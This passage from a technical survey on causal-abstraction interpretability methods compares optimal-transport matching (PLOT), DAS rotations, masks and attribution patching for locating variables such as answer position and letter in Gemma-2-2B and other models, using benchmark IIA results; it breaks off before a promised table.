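Matching the variables jointly can change which sites are chosen. Suppose variable 1 has a transport cost of 0.1 at site 1 and 0.9 at site 2, while variable 2 has costs of 0.3 and 0.4. Ranking the sites separately for each variable would choose site 1 for both. Balanced transport has to use both sites, so it matches variable 2 to site 2, which gives the lowest total cost under that constraint. This match is better if each variable has its own site, as it should when the sites are separate sets of coordinates in a constructive abstraction, but it is wrong if the sites are whole layers and both variables are in the same layer.

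This reason is in some tension with the ability to leave sites unmatched, because the column totals make the variables compete for sites, and relaxing them weakens the joint matching. If the penalty for missing these totals is zero, each row becomes a separate softmax over negative costs. *On the Convergence of Semi-Relaxed Sinkhorn with Marginal Constraint and OT Distance Gaps* (2022) describes the same limit without smoothing, where every point takes its lowest-cost match.

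In that limit, transport is very close to cosine matching. The squared distance between two signatures is

$$\lVert u_i - v_j\rVert^2 = \lVert u_i\rVert^2 + \lVert v_j\rVert^2 - 2\,u_i^{\top}v_j$$

If all the sites have signatures of the same length, the site with the lowest cost is always the one with the highest cosine. The letter-score signatures have the same length, except at sites with no average effect for one of the three kinds of source. Cosine matching on these signatures is therefore roughly one-sided transport with $\rho = 0$ and a fixed, rather large $\varepsilon$. The experiment mainly compares that setting with a search over several values of $\rho$ and a smaller $\varepsilon$.

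PLOT's results on this task depend mostly on measuring effects and calibrating handles, and transport may add a few points on the answer position. Someone with limited computing time could reasonably start with cosine or IIA matching. The case for transport would be stronger if it did clearly better on a task where many variables were candidates for the same sites, but the comparison covers only two variables.

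### Transport between two explicit causal models

Before PLOT, *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) applied optimal transport to causal abstraction. It introduced COTA, which aligns two explicit causal models of the same system at different levels of detail. In the detailed model of one example, smoking causes tar in the lungs and tar causes cancer, while the simpler model leaves out the tar.

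COTA requires the causal graphs of both models, samples from each model with and without interventions, and a map from each intervention on the detailed model to the corresponding one on the simple model. It computes a transport plan for each pair of matching interventions and combines the plans into one translation from detailed states to simple states.

The plans move probability mass between states of the two models, such as a smoker with tar and cancer in one and a smoker with cancer in the other. The transport cost is lower if the two states are compatible with more of the corresponding interventions. COTA also penalises plans that break the rules of do-calculus, which relate a system's behaviour under intervention to its ordinary behaviour. The error measures how far the translated distribution is from the simple model's own. On one version of the lung-cancer example, COTA's best setting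 had an error of 0.010, while solving for each plan separately with the same transport costs gave 0.013.

PLOT can't take the map between interventions as given, because its purpose is to find that map. A researcher who knew which change to Gemma-2-2B corresponded to changing the answer position would already have the handle. COTA needs the map in advance, but unlike PLOT, it produces a way to read the state of the simple model from the state of the detailed one.

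COTA would also be hard to apply directly to a neural network. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible states, or with the square if it uses faster Sinkhorn methods. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, one layer of 16 neurons would have 65,536 states. PLOT's coupling has one row for each variable and one column for each site, so it has 96 entries for the whole three-layer network.

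## Searching from layers down to coordinates

PLOT could match all 48 neurons of the hierarchical equality network at once, but a single activation vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers. Swapping every small block of every layer takes hundreds of thousands of runs. A researcher can avoid most of them by choosing a layer first and then searching only inside it, provided that the first step doesn't discard the right layer.

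### Swapping the whole vector at each layer

The simplest way to search over layers is to replace the entire vector at one token with the vector from the source input, one layer at a time, and check which answer the model outputs. With 200 pairs of inputs, searching all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B takes 5,200 swaps and no training.

In the banana question, we can replace the last token's vector with the one from the source that changes both the order and the letters. In an early layer, this vector probably contains nothing about the options yet, so the answer stays C. If the model has worked out the position by some later layer but hasn't looked up the letter, swapping there changes the answer to B. Close to the output, the swap changes it to T, the source's answer.

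Mueller and colleagues include this search in their benchmark as a baseline called Full Vector. Of the two token positions they tried at each layer, they kept the better score. The IIA scores on the multiple-choice task were:

| Model | Answer letter, average over layers | Answer letter, best layer | Answer position, average over layers | Answer position, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 61% | 100% | 44% | 77% |
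| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 100% | 46% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 35% | 99% | 49% | 99% |

Mueller and colleagues point out that the 100% for the answer letter is logically guaranteed. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the last token's vector alone, so replacing that vector has to produce the source's answer, even if the network never represented the position.

The averages for the answer position are also close to what a useless swap would score. Each score is an average over the three kinds of source. A swap with no effect is right when only the letters change, and a swap that copies the source's whole answer is right when only the order changes, so either one scores about 33%. Gemma-2-2B's average of 44% is only 11 points better. The best layer's 77% is much stronger evidence, because a swap can score that high only if it often moves the position without the letter.

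A whole-vector swap moves every variable in the vector, so at a layer that holds both the position and the letter, it produces T where the position hypothesis predicts B. This also lowers the results for the letter, which averaged 61% across the same layers with whole-vector swaps and 95% with DAS.

The choice of pairs can also mislead the search. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B using pairs such as 27 + 64 (base) and 21 + 60 (source). Removing the carry from the base changes its answer from 91 to 81, which is also the source's answer. Swaps at the last token seemed to locate the carry in the middle layers. The researchers think these layers more likely hold the finished tens digit, which always changes with the carry in such pairs.

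Using 42 + 29 as the source distinguishes the two explanations. Both sums carry a 1, so swapping the carry should leave the answer at 91, while copying the tens digit would change it to 71. On randomly chosen pairs like this one, both whole-vector swaps and DAS failed completely.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses pairs of inputs designed to separate variables in models that control robots. Its causal model of picking up an object includes the scene layout, the requested object and the target location. Suppose the base scene has a cup on the left and a ball on the right, and the robot is asked for the cup. In the source scene, the ball is on the left, and the robot is asked for the ball. A swap that moves the requested object from source to base should send the robot to the right, while one that moves the target location should still send it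 to the left. The paper combines three kinds of comparison to determine which variable a swap moves.

### Estimating swaps from a gradient

Testing 26 whole vectors takes little compute, but there are far more smaller sites to test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Swapping each one would take a separate run.

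Attribution patching estimates all these swaps together. The researcher picks a number $M$ that summarises the output, such as the logit of B minus the logit of C. The estimated effect of swapping a site is

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \big(h(s) - h(b)\big)$$

where the gradient $\nabla M$ gives the change in $M$ for a small change in each coordinate of the site, measured on the base. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every site. Each pair of inputs therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many sites there are. Kramár and colleagues then make real swaps at the sites with the largest estimates, to check them.

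The estimate assumes that $M$ changes along a straight line. In the two-neuron network for "p and q", suppose $M$ is the probability of "true", $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first neuron raises the score from −1.20 to −0.26 and the probability by 0.204. The gradient estimate is fairly close, at 0.167. If the scores were ten times as large, copying the neuron would raise the probability by 0.069, but the estimate would be only 0.00006, because the probability curve is almost flat at a score of −12.

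Using the score itself as $M$ would avoid this problem here. But attention heads also use a softmax to determine how much each token contributes, which creates similar flat regions inside the network. Kramár and colleagues found that these regions cause attribution patching to miss important sites. Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after them.

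They also found sites whose effects nearly cancel. For example, a site might raise $M$ by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the effect through later layers is overestimated by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. To reduce such errors, they repeated the backward pass with a different layer's gradient removed each time and averaged the absolute values of the estimates.

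Missed sites are a bigger problem than false alarms, because researchers make real swaps only at sites with high estimates. So Kramár and colleagues also swap random groups of the remaining sites to put a statistical limit on how much the search could have missed.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, improve the estimate by adding the next term of the approximation:

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = h(s) - h(b)$$

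where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. In the first example, this term adds 0.042, which brings the estimate to 0.209 against a true effect of 0.204. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also indicates how far to trust it. This ratio is 0.25 in the first example and 4.7 in the version with larger scores, where even the corrected estimate is only 0.0003. Dividing that swap into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives 0.047, much closer to the true 0.069.

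Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a swap. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. With five steps, their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, another method for tracing an output back through a network.

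Gradient estimates can fail even when the sites are whole layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with real swaps in robot-control models. In one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation between the two was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. One type of input change had the largest positive estimated effect, but its real effect was negative. Gradient estimates are less reliable for large swaps because the first term they leave out grows with the square of the change. Real swaps therefore make more sense for a few dozen layers, and gradient estimates are better saved for large numbers of small sites.

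### Importance and identity

A more accurate estimate still wouldn't show which variable a component carries. Suppose the source of the banana question only reorders the colours, and $M$ is the logit of B minus the logit of C. A component that carries the position and one that carries the letter both raise $M$, so attribution patching scores both as important.

Mueller and colleagues have separate tracks for these two problems. The circuit track is for finding the components and connections a model needs for a task, and the causal variable track is for finding where it holds a particular quantity. Attribution patching does well on circuits. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2-2B, its circuits had an average distance of 0.08 from the full model's behaviour, compared with 0.68 for random circuits. A variant that averages gradients over several points reduced the distance to 0.06. These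 circuits could include components for the position, the letter and anything else the task requires, but the components are not labelled.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes a competition that kept the two tracks separate. Some entrants improved their circuits by removing connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. Even for a circuit, good estimates for individual components may not be enough. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) warns that they don't guarantee a faithful result when researchers intervene on the components together.

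A researcher could make the estimates more specific by using the source with both changes and calculating separate gradients for B, which the position predicts, and T, which the letter predicts. An effect signature is similar, but it uses real swaps and records changes in the scores of all 26 letters.

### Matching in stages

PLOT uses effect signatures to choose layers as well as the sites inside them. On the multiple-choice task, the two-stage version works as follows:

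1. Swap the last token's whole vector at each layer, and compute a coupling between the two variables and the 26 layers.
2. For each variable, test the six layers with the most mass by swapping their whole vectors on calibration pairs, and keep the layer with the highest IIA.
3. Divide the vector at that layer into smaller sites, and measure a signature for each.
4. Compute a new coupling between the variables and these sites, and calibrate a handle from it.

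PLOT runs the first two steps with several settings for unbalanced transport and uses the calibration scores to choose between them. The smaller sites are either blocks of 32 to 1,152 ordinary coordinates or up to 64 groups of principal components. The two variables can end up in different layers.

Chang and colleagues also describe searches with more stages, such as one that starts with token positions. Another option is to stop after step 2 and train DAS at the selected layer, which they call PLOT-DAS.

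The six block sizes divide one vector into 141 candidate sites. Matching all of them in 26 layers would take 733,200 swaps, with 200 pairs for each of 3,666 sites. The staged search measures 26 whole layers and then 141 sites in each of two layers, which takes 61,600 swaps. Calibration adds about 282,000 runs to either search, because it tests up to 704 handles for each variable on 200 pairs. With calibration included, the staged search reduces the total by a factor of nearly three. The measured time fell from 113 minutes to 49, a factor of 2.3.

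Gradients might reduce this further. Estimating the letter-score signatures of every site would take 5,200 backward passes, one for each of the 26 letters on each of 200 pairs. Chang and colleagues mention approximate signatures as a way to scale PLOT to larger models, but their experiments use real swaps.

### Carries in a recurrent network

Chang and colleagues compared the one-stage and two-stage searches on the small recurrent network that adds 4-bit numbers. The network reads the bits from right to left and gives the correct sum for all 256 inputs. The coarse sites are its four states, one after each pair of bits, and the variables are the three internal carries.

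For example, let the base be 3 + 1, or 0011 + 0001 in binary, and the source be 2 + 1, or 0010 + 0001. The rightmost bits produce a carry in the base but not in the source. Removing that carry from the base changes its answer from 4 to 2. But the network also reads the rightmost bit of the answer from the same state, so replacing the whole state with the source's changes that bit too, and the answer becomes 3. A search that finds the right state still has to separate the carry from the output bit.

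The researchers paired each base with 26 sources. Eight of them flip one input bit, and the other 18 change a particular carry. The test gives equal weight to sensitive and invariant pairs, so a handle that does nothing scores 50%. The averages over five seeds were:

| Method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, ordinary coordinates | 76.7% | 24.6 seconds |
| One stage, principal components | 90.0% | 24.7 seconds |
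| Two stages, ordinary coordinates | 79.2% | 20.1 seconds |
| Two stages, principal components | 93.6% | 20.4 seconds |
| PLOT-DAS | 99.1% | 15.2 seconds |
| Full DAS | 99.1% | 54.7 seconds |

Switching from ordinary coordinates to principal components improved IIA by 13 to 14 points, while adding a second stage improved it by only 2.5 to 3.6. If the runs are independent, the improvements from the second stage are about 1.4 standard errors for ordinary coordinates and 1.3 for principal components, so the evidence for them is weak.

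The handles from one run suggest why the basis matters. With ordinary coordinates, the one-stage search selected all 16 numbers of a state for each carry, so it couldn't separate the carry from the output bit. The two-stage search selected 8, 16 and 8 coordinates for the three carries. With principal components, it needed only 1, 2 and 1 directions, which suggests that the carries lie along directions that mix several coordinates and are close to the ones PCA finds.

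PLOT-DAS matched full DAS because its first stage found the right states. In the run with published handles, the two methods learned the same handles. PLOT-DAS saves most of its time by training 15 rotations instead of 60. Even though it uses gradients, it was also faster than PLOT without DAS, because PLOT has to calibrate many handles, while rotations train quickly on such a small network.

This is an easy test of the first stage, though, because there are only four states to choose from and the network's design almost determines the answer. One step can influence the next only through the state, so whatever the network uses as a carry has to be in the state between those two steps. A transformer's layers don't restrict a variable's location in this way.

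### When the first stage picks the wrong layer

On the multiple-choice task, Chang and colleagues compared balanced and unbalanced transport for choosing a layer. Both methods selected layer 24 for the answer letter in every run, and whole-vector swaps there scored between 96.5% and 98.5%.

At the answer position, however, balanced transport chose layer 6 in all five runs, with an IIA of 0%. Unbalanced transport chose layer 17 in three runs, with an IIA of about 77%, and layer 19 in the other two, with an IIA of about 69%.

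The calibration test couldn't prevent this failure because it only picks the best of the six layers with the most mass. If the best one scored 0%, the other five did too. All the calibration pairs are sensitive, so a swap with no effect scores 0%. Because balanced transport has to use every layer, it seems to have filled the answer position's shortlist with layers that don't affect the answer.

Later stages search only the selected layer, so they can't correct a wrong choice of layer. Neither dividing layer 6 into smaller blocks nor training DAS there will recover a variable held at layer 17. The score of 0% makes the mistake obvious here, but it would be harder to recognise if the layer had a mediocre score, because the researcher wouldn't know that a better layer existed.

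Keeping several layers for each variable would provide some protection against choosing the wrong layer, but only if the right one is among them. With ten DAS rotations per layer, keeping three layers instead of one for each of the two variables would add 40 rotations, or about 39 minutes. That is still far less than the full DAS search takes.

Testing whole vectors also favours layers where the position is available but the letter hasn't been looked up yet, even if DAS could separate the two variables at a later layer. Consistent with this, the layers PLOT chose for the position come before the one it chose for the letter.

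On this task, the second stage did not appear to improve accuracy much. The whole-vector swaps that unbalanced transport selected averaged 73.8% for the position and 97.4% for the letter on the calibration pairs, or 85.6% overall. After the second stage, accuracy on the test pairs averaged 83.3% with ordinary coordinates and 86.1% with principal components. The comparison is inexact because the scores come from different pairs, and PLOT used the calibration scores to choose the layers, which slightly inflates them.

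Part of the reason is that the researchers limited each handle to 1,152 dimensions, half the width of the vector, so the second stage couldn't use everything the whole-vector swap did. A smaller handle should be less likely to disturb other variables, but this test can't detect that benefit because it contains only sensitive pairs.

The second stage may not have narrowed the search much for the letter, either. In one run, it selected 282 principal components at layer 24, but the handle sizes in that run suggest that PCA kept only 282 in total, so the handle would have swapped all of them.

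### When there is no first stage

Matching small sites in every layer at once avoids committing to a single layer, but on the multiple-choice task it was slower and usually less accurate. Chang and colleagues tested it with their default letter-score signature and with the KL signature, which records how much the output changes but not which letter it changes to:

| Sites | Signature | One stage | Two stages |
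|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of coordinates | Letter scores | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| Blocks of coordinates | KL | 0.85% | 86.2% |
| Principal components | Letter scores | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Principal components | KL | 48.4% | 86.6% |

With blocks of coordinates, the KL signature gave the best result in the two-stage search but failed almost completely in the one-stage search. Anyone comparing signatures with only one of these searches would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

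The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but the KL signature is especially likely to match the wrong sites. Nearly every source changes the answer letter, so that variable's signature is almost entirely ones, and any swap that disrupts the output on every pair will look like a good match. The two-stage search is partly protected because it tests six whole layers individually by IIA, so the right layer only has to be among those six. With the smallest blocks, a one-stage search has to place the right sites among the top five of 1,872. With the largest blocks there are 52 sites, but the limit on handle size allows just one, so the right site has to rank first.

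Even with letter scores, the one-stage search over blocks was unreliable. It averaged 42.9% for the answer position, with a standard deviation of 33.8 points across seeds, while the two-stage search averaged 76.3%. In one run, the one-stage search selected 576 coordinates at layer 5, while the two-stage search selected 512 at layer 17.

Principal components probably did better in the one-stage search because their largest site contains everything PCA kept from a layer, so swapping it is close to swapping the whole vector. The largest block of ordinary coordinates is only half a vector. The one-stage search with principal components therefore includes something like a search over layers.

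A one-stage search can also combine sites from several layers, which a two-stage search can't do because it chooses one layer for each variable. In one run, the one-stage handle for the answer position used 705 principal components across layers 14, 17, 20, 21 and 23, while the two-stage handle used 141, all at layer 17. Both methods averaged 76.4% accuracy on that variable, so the extra layers made no difference here, but they could matter for a variable like the subject's position in GPT-2-small, which was spread across attention heads in two layers.

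## How much accuracy the cheaper searches give up

A full DAS search trains a rotation at every layer, so it is a natural baseline for methods that search less. Chang and colleagues ran it and several such methods on the multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, searching only the last token in each case. The scores below are average IIA over five seeds, on 200 sensitive test pairs for each variable. The layers and handle sizes come from one of the five runs.

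| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | Average | Minutes | Position handle | Letter handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAS | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 | Layer 17, 32 directions | Layer 20, 512 directions |
| PLOT-DAS | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 | Layer 17, 256 directions | Layer 24, 128 directions |
| Two-stage PLOT, principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 | Layer 17, 141 components | Layer 24, 282 components |
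| DBM, principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 | Layer 17, 219 components | Layer 23, 246 components |
| Two-stage PLOT, ordinary coordinates | 76.3% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 49 | Layer 17, 512 coordinates | Layer 24, 1,024 coordinates |
| DBM, SAE features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 | Layer 20, 109 features | Layer 23, 166 features |
| DBM, ordinary coordinates | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 | Layer 17, 1,152 coordinates | Layer 23, 1,142 coordinates |

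The faster searches are only slightly less accurate on average, though the averages combine two variables on which the methods behave very differently. PLOT-DAS is 2.1 points behind full DAS and takes a twentieth of the time. If the runs are independent, that gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it might not be real. PLOT's own handles on principal components are 3.5 points behind.

### A loss on position and a gain on letter

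PLOT's handle on principal components fails on about 47 of the 200 test pairs for the answer position, compared with 16 for full DAS. It fails on about 8 for the answer letter, where full DAS fails on 26. Both differences are more than three standard errors, but they mostly cancel in the average.

The gain on the answer letter matters less than it appears to. On a sensitive pair for the letter, the causal model predicts the source's own answer, so a handle can score well by copying as much as possible from the source. Whole-vector swaps at layer 24 scored about 97% on the calibration pairs, better than any method in the table. The letter scores therefore show whether a handle moves enough information but don't penalise moving too much.

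A rotation could probably also do better than the 87% DAS reached. The full search trained rotations at layer 24 with up to 1,152 directions, enough to include all 282 components that PLOT swapped there. Good directions were probably available, but training didn't find them or calibration didn't select them. Overfitting is a plausible cause, because choosing 512 directions in a 2,304-dimensional space means fitting 917,504 parameters, and DAS had only 200 pairs to fit them on.

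Position is the harder test because the handle has to transfer the position without also transferring the letter. Suppose that half the position pairs change the letters too, and the other half only reorder the colours, so that copying the letter is enough to get them right. If both methods succeed on all the reordered pairs, PLOT's overall accuracy of 76.4% implies 52.8% on the pairs that distinguish the two variables, and full DAS's 92.2% implies 84.4%. The gap between the methods on those pairs would then be 31.6 points, compared with 15.8 overall.

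PLOT-DAS trains a rotation at the layer PLOT selects, instead of calibrating a handle on principal components. This raises the position score from 76.4% to 88.1%, closing about three quarters of the gap to full DAS. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from the choice of directions, and only a small part from the choice of layer.

For the position, refining the handle within the layer mainly made it smaller, since whole-vector swaps had already averaged 73.8% on the calibration pairs. The smaller size is partly misleading, because the questions are so alike that their activations vary along only a few hundred directions, and 141 components may carry most of the difference between base and source. The best position score without DAS was 82.5%, almost ten points below full DAS, and came from PLOT on ordinary coordinates with the KL signature.

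A researcher could use a different method for each variable. Taking the position from PLOT-DAS and the letter from PLOT's principal components would give an average of 92%, higher than full DAS, in about an hour and a half. Chang and colleagues didn't test this combination, and choosing the method for each variable fairly would require calibration pairs. The weakness of the letter test would also still apply.

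### Masks are faster than PLOT's own handles

On principal components, DBM and PLOT are equally accurate within the margin of error, but DBM takes 15 minutes and PLOT takes 68. PLOT is slower because it tests hundreds of handles one by one, whereas DBM uses gradient descent to adjust all the gates of a mask together. Avoiding gradients therefore saved no time on this task, but it might still help when there is enough memory to run a network but not to compute its gradients.

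On ordinary coordinates, PLOT is slower than the mask but much more accurate for the letter, at 90.3% compared with 66.1%. Both methods swapped about half the vector, so the amount swapped doesn't explain the difference. PLOT probably does better because, unlike a mask, it can swap a site at more than full strength. Overshooting on half the coordinates may make up for leaving the other half unchanged. The two methods also selected different layers in the run with published handles, which could explain some of the gap.

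For the position variable, the choice of basis makes little difference to a mask's accuracy. The mask scored 78.8% on ordinary coordinates, 77.0% on principal components, and somewhat lower on SAE features. All three scores are well below that of a learned rotation. PLOT-DAS scores 11 points higher than a mask on principal components and takes ten minutes longer.

### What the twenty-fold speed-up is measured against

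Full DAS trained 520 rotations, while PLOT-DAS trained only 20, with ten at a single layer for each variable. At an average of 59 seconds per rotation, those 20 take just under 20 minutes, which leaves five to six minutes for choosing the layers.

The speed-up is much smaller if the researcher would have searched a smaller grid anyway. These estimates assume that every rotation takes the average time:

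| Grid | Rotations without PLOT | Minutes without PLOT | Minutes with PLOT | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer, ten sizes | 520 | 510 | 25 | 20 times |
| Every layer, one size | 52 | 51 | 8 | 7 times |
| Every fifth layer, ten sizes | 120 | 118 | 25 | 5 times |
| Every fifth layer, one size | 12 | 12 | 8 | 1.5 times |

A smaller grid may skip the best layer or size. The speed-up would probably grow if the search covered more token positions, because full DAS would need another 520 rotations for each added position, while PLOT-DAS would need only more swaps to choose between positions.

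Optimal transport may not be necessary for this saving. A researcher could test whole-vector swaps at all 26 layers instead of only the six with the most mass. That would take 10,400 runs for both variables, which is feasible, and would always find the layer with the best calibration score. The transport step would matter more if there were too many coarse sites to test each one.

These results also come from one model, one token position and one kind of question. Because the comparison used only sensitive test pairs, it can't show whether the handles found with less compute are less selective than the ones DAS learns.

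### MIB's comparison across tasks

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB as a lasting test of this kind. Every task comes with fixed pairs of base and source inputs, divided into training, validation and test sets. Researchers submit a location and a featurizer, and the organisers measure IIA on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

The benchmark also has a harder multiple-choice task, taken from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The benchmark's causal variable track uses the easier part of ARC. The causal model is the same as for the banana question, with a position and a letter, but finding the right option requires some knowledge of science. The third task in this comparison is the one about a city's continent, country and language.

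For each method, the table gives IIA at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets. The three right-hand columns give results for masks trained with DBM.

| Model and variable | DAS | Ordinary coordinates | Principal components | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, position, colours | 93% (77%) | 84% (63%) | 81% (52%) | 65% (51%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, position, ARC | 88% (76%) | 80% (63%) | 81% (64%) | 70% (54%) |
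| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 85% (75%) | 71% (66%) | 70% (63%) | 72% (64%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 67% (57%) | 65% (53%) | 53% (47%) | 56% (49%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 70% (62%) | 58% (54%) | 56% (50%) | 59% (53%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, position, colours | 91% (77%) | 73% (66%) | 74% (53%) | 65% (58%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, position, ARC | 84% (74%) | 82% (69%) | 83% (72%) | 67% (55%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 83% (75%) | 80% (68%) | 74% (62%) | 72% (64%) |
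| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 64% (58%) | 59% (53%) | 54% (48%) | 57% (50%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 70% (63%) | 64% (58%) | 57% (53%) | 57% (55%) |

DAS scores highest in every row. At the best layer, it beats masks on ordinary coordinates by about eight points on average, with leads ranging from 2 to 18. On ARC with Llama-3.1-8B, a mask on principal components is only one point behind. Mueller and colleagues aren't surprised that DAS does best, because it is the only method here that uses the causal model to build its directions. The others use it only to choose among existing directions.

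Some of the lower scores mean very little. Masks on principal components scored 53% and 54% for the country variable, barely above the 50% that an intervention with no effect would score. Even DAS scored only 67% and 64%.

Each cell gives the score at the best layer and the average across layers. The best-layer score is the relevant one if a search can find that layer. The average is closer to what a researcher should expect from a layer picked without much evidence, and it is also higher for methods that can separate the variables at many depths. The gap is especially large for principal components on the colour questions, where Gemma-2-2B's position score is 81% at the best layer but 52% on average.

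The amount of training data may explain part of this. DAS and the masks had about 300 training pairs for the colour questions and about 9,000 for ARC. For Gemma-2-2B's position, masks on principal components averaged 64% on ARC, 12 points higher than on the colour questions, while masks on ordinary coordinates averaged 63% on both tasks. That fits the researchers' suspicion that their components were poor because they had so few examples. But the best-layer score for principal components was 81% on both tasks, so more data doesn't seem to help at a good layer.

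The letter scores at the best layer are almost useless for comparing methods, because swapping the whole vector gets 100%. Masks on ordinary coordinates reached 99% or 100% on both question types in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Averages across layers separate the methods better. For Gemma-2-2B on ARC, DAS averaged 88%, ordinary coordinates 82%, principal components 78% and SAE features 70%.

Even these averages need to be read carefully, because one of the two token positions they cover is the letter beside the correct option, which is part of the prompt. A successful swap there in an early layer may amount to editing the prompt, so it doesn't show that the network has looked up its answer by that layer.

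In some models, the methods score nearly the same. In Qwen-2.5-0.5B, DAS, masks on ordinary coordinates, masks on principal components and whole-vector swaps all scored 99% or 100% for the position at the best layer.

### Why the two sets of scores differ

Both groups tested DAS and the same three kinds of mask on colour questions with Gemma-2-2B, so it is tempting to compare their numbers directly:

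| Method | Position, Mueller and colleagues, best layer | Position, Chang and colleagues | Letter, Mueller and colleagues, best layer | Letter, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 93% | 92.2% | 97% | 87.0% |
| DBM, ordinary coordinates | 84% | 78.8% | 99% | 66.1% |
| DBM, principal components | 81% | 77.0% | 96% | 94.4% |
| DBM, SAE features | 65% | 71.3% | 90% | 79.9% |

The two position columns rank the methods in the same order, but the scores measure different things. Mueller and colleagues average over all three kinds of source, while Chang and colleagues use only pairs on which the variable changes. A handle that copies the source's whole answer would score about 33% for position in the first test and about 50% in the second.

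The benchmark's rule for accepting an answer is also looser, and the searches differ. Mueller and colleagues tried two token positions but fixed the number of DAS directions in advance, at 16 for the position variable and half the vector's width for the letter variable. Chang and colleagues tried ten sizes at one token.

The benchmark's published dataset has only 110 training questions and 50 in each of the other sets, so Chang and colleagues generated 10,000 questions. But they fitted each method on 200 pairs, fewer than the 300 or so that Mueller and colleagues used. The extra questions mainly gave them separate pairs for calibration and testing, and new samples for each seed.

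A score from only 50 test questions can vary a lot by chance. With three sources each, the questions give at most 150 pairs, and a score of 84% on 150 independent pairs has a standard error of about three points. Reporting the best of 26 layers also makes a lucky score more likely. Chang and colleagues avoided this bias by choosing each layer on calibration pairs before measuring the result on the test set.

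The largest difference between the two studies is for the letter, where masks on ordinary coordinates scored 99% in one and 66.1% in the other. Mueller and colleagues trained their masks without a penalty on open gates, so a mask could open nearly every gate in a late layer, which amounts to swapping the whole vector. The mask in Chang and colleagues' published run used 1,142 coordinates, just under their limit of half the vector. The 99% is therefore weak evidence that the letter is stored in particular neurons.

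The agreement on DAS for the position is more informative. Mueller and colleagues reached 93% with 16 directions, and Chang and colleagues' published handle used 32. These two different tests suggest that intervening on a fairly small subspace changes the position but not the letter. None of the bases that take less compute to find isolates that subspace nearly as well.

### Non-linear training in the 2025 competition

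The competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* describes had only one entrant for causal variables, a team led in its paper's author list by Lea Hirlimann. The team submitted two variants of DAS. One passes the features through a small neural network during training:

$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(W_u x), \qquad \hat{x} = \tanh(W_d u)$$

Here $x$ holds the mixed features, and $W_u$ and $W_d$ are learned matrices. GELU and tanh are nonlinear, so the result can depend on combinations of features that a rotation treats separately. The simpler variant, called orthogonal, uses only the tanh step.

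Both variants did much better than the original DAS on cities with Llama-3.1-8B. At the best layer, the orthogonal version raised the score from 83% to 89% for continent, from 64% to 79% for country and from 70% to 79% for language. The version with the small network scored within a point of it on all three. The gains were smaller on colour questions with the same model, where the small network raised the best-layer score for position from 91% to 94% and the average over layers from 77% to 81%. The team submitted no results for Gemma-2-2B, so these scores can't be compared with Chang and colleagues'.

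The organisers state that the small network is used only during training. If the final swap uses just the rotation, the improvement comes from finding better straight directions and doesn't show that the network under study stores the variables along curves. Some of the improvement could also come from tuning, since Mueller and colleagues didn't search exhaustively for the best settings for their original DAS. Either way, the 15-point gain for the country means that the DAS scores in MIB aren't the highest achievable, and that the methods that need less compute may give up more accuracy than a comparison with those scores suggests.

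### Dividing activation space into regions

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) propose a basis whose directions vary across the activation space. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides the space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own. One region they found in Llama-3.1-8B covers genres of fiction. Its centre promotes words such as "thriller" and "comedy", and its directions distinguish fantasy, television series and spy stories.

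An MFA approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_k R_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k(x)\big)$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, and $\hat{z}_k$ gives the position of $x$ along them. The weight $R_k$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the region. Because the weights depend on $x$ in a non-linear way, a swap can move an activation from one region to another, which isn't the same as moving it along a fixed direction.

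The method learns the regions without a causal model. To locate a variable, the researchers then train a DBM mask over the centres and directions, just as others do with SAE features. Their scores on MIB's validation sets, with the earlier results they compare them to, were:

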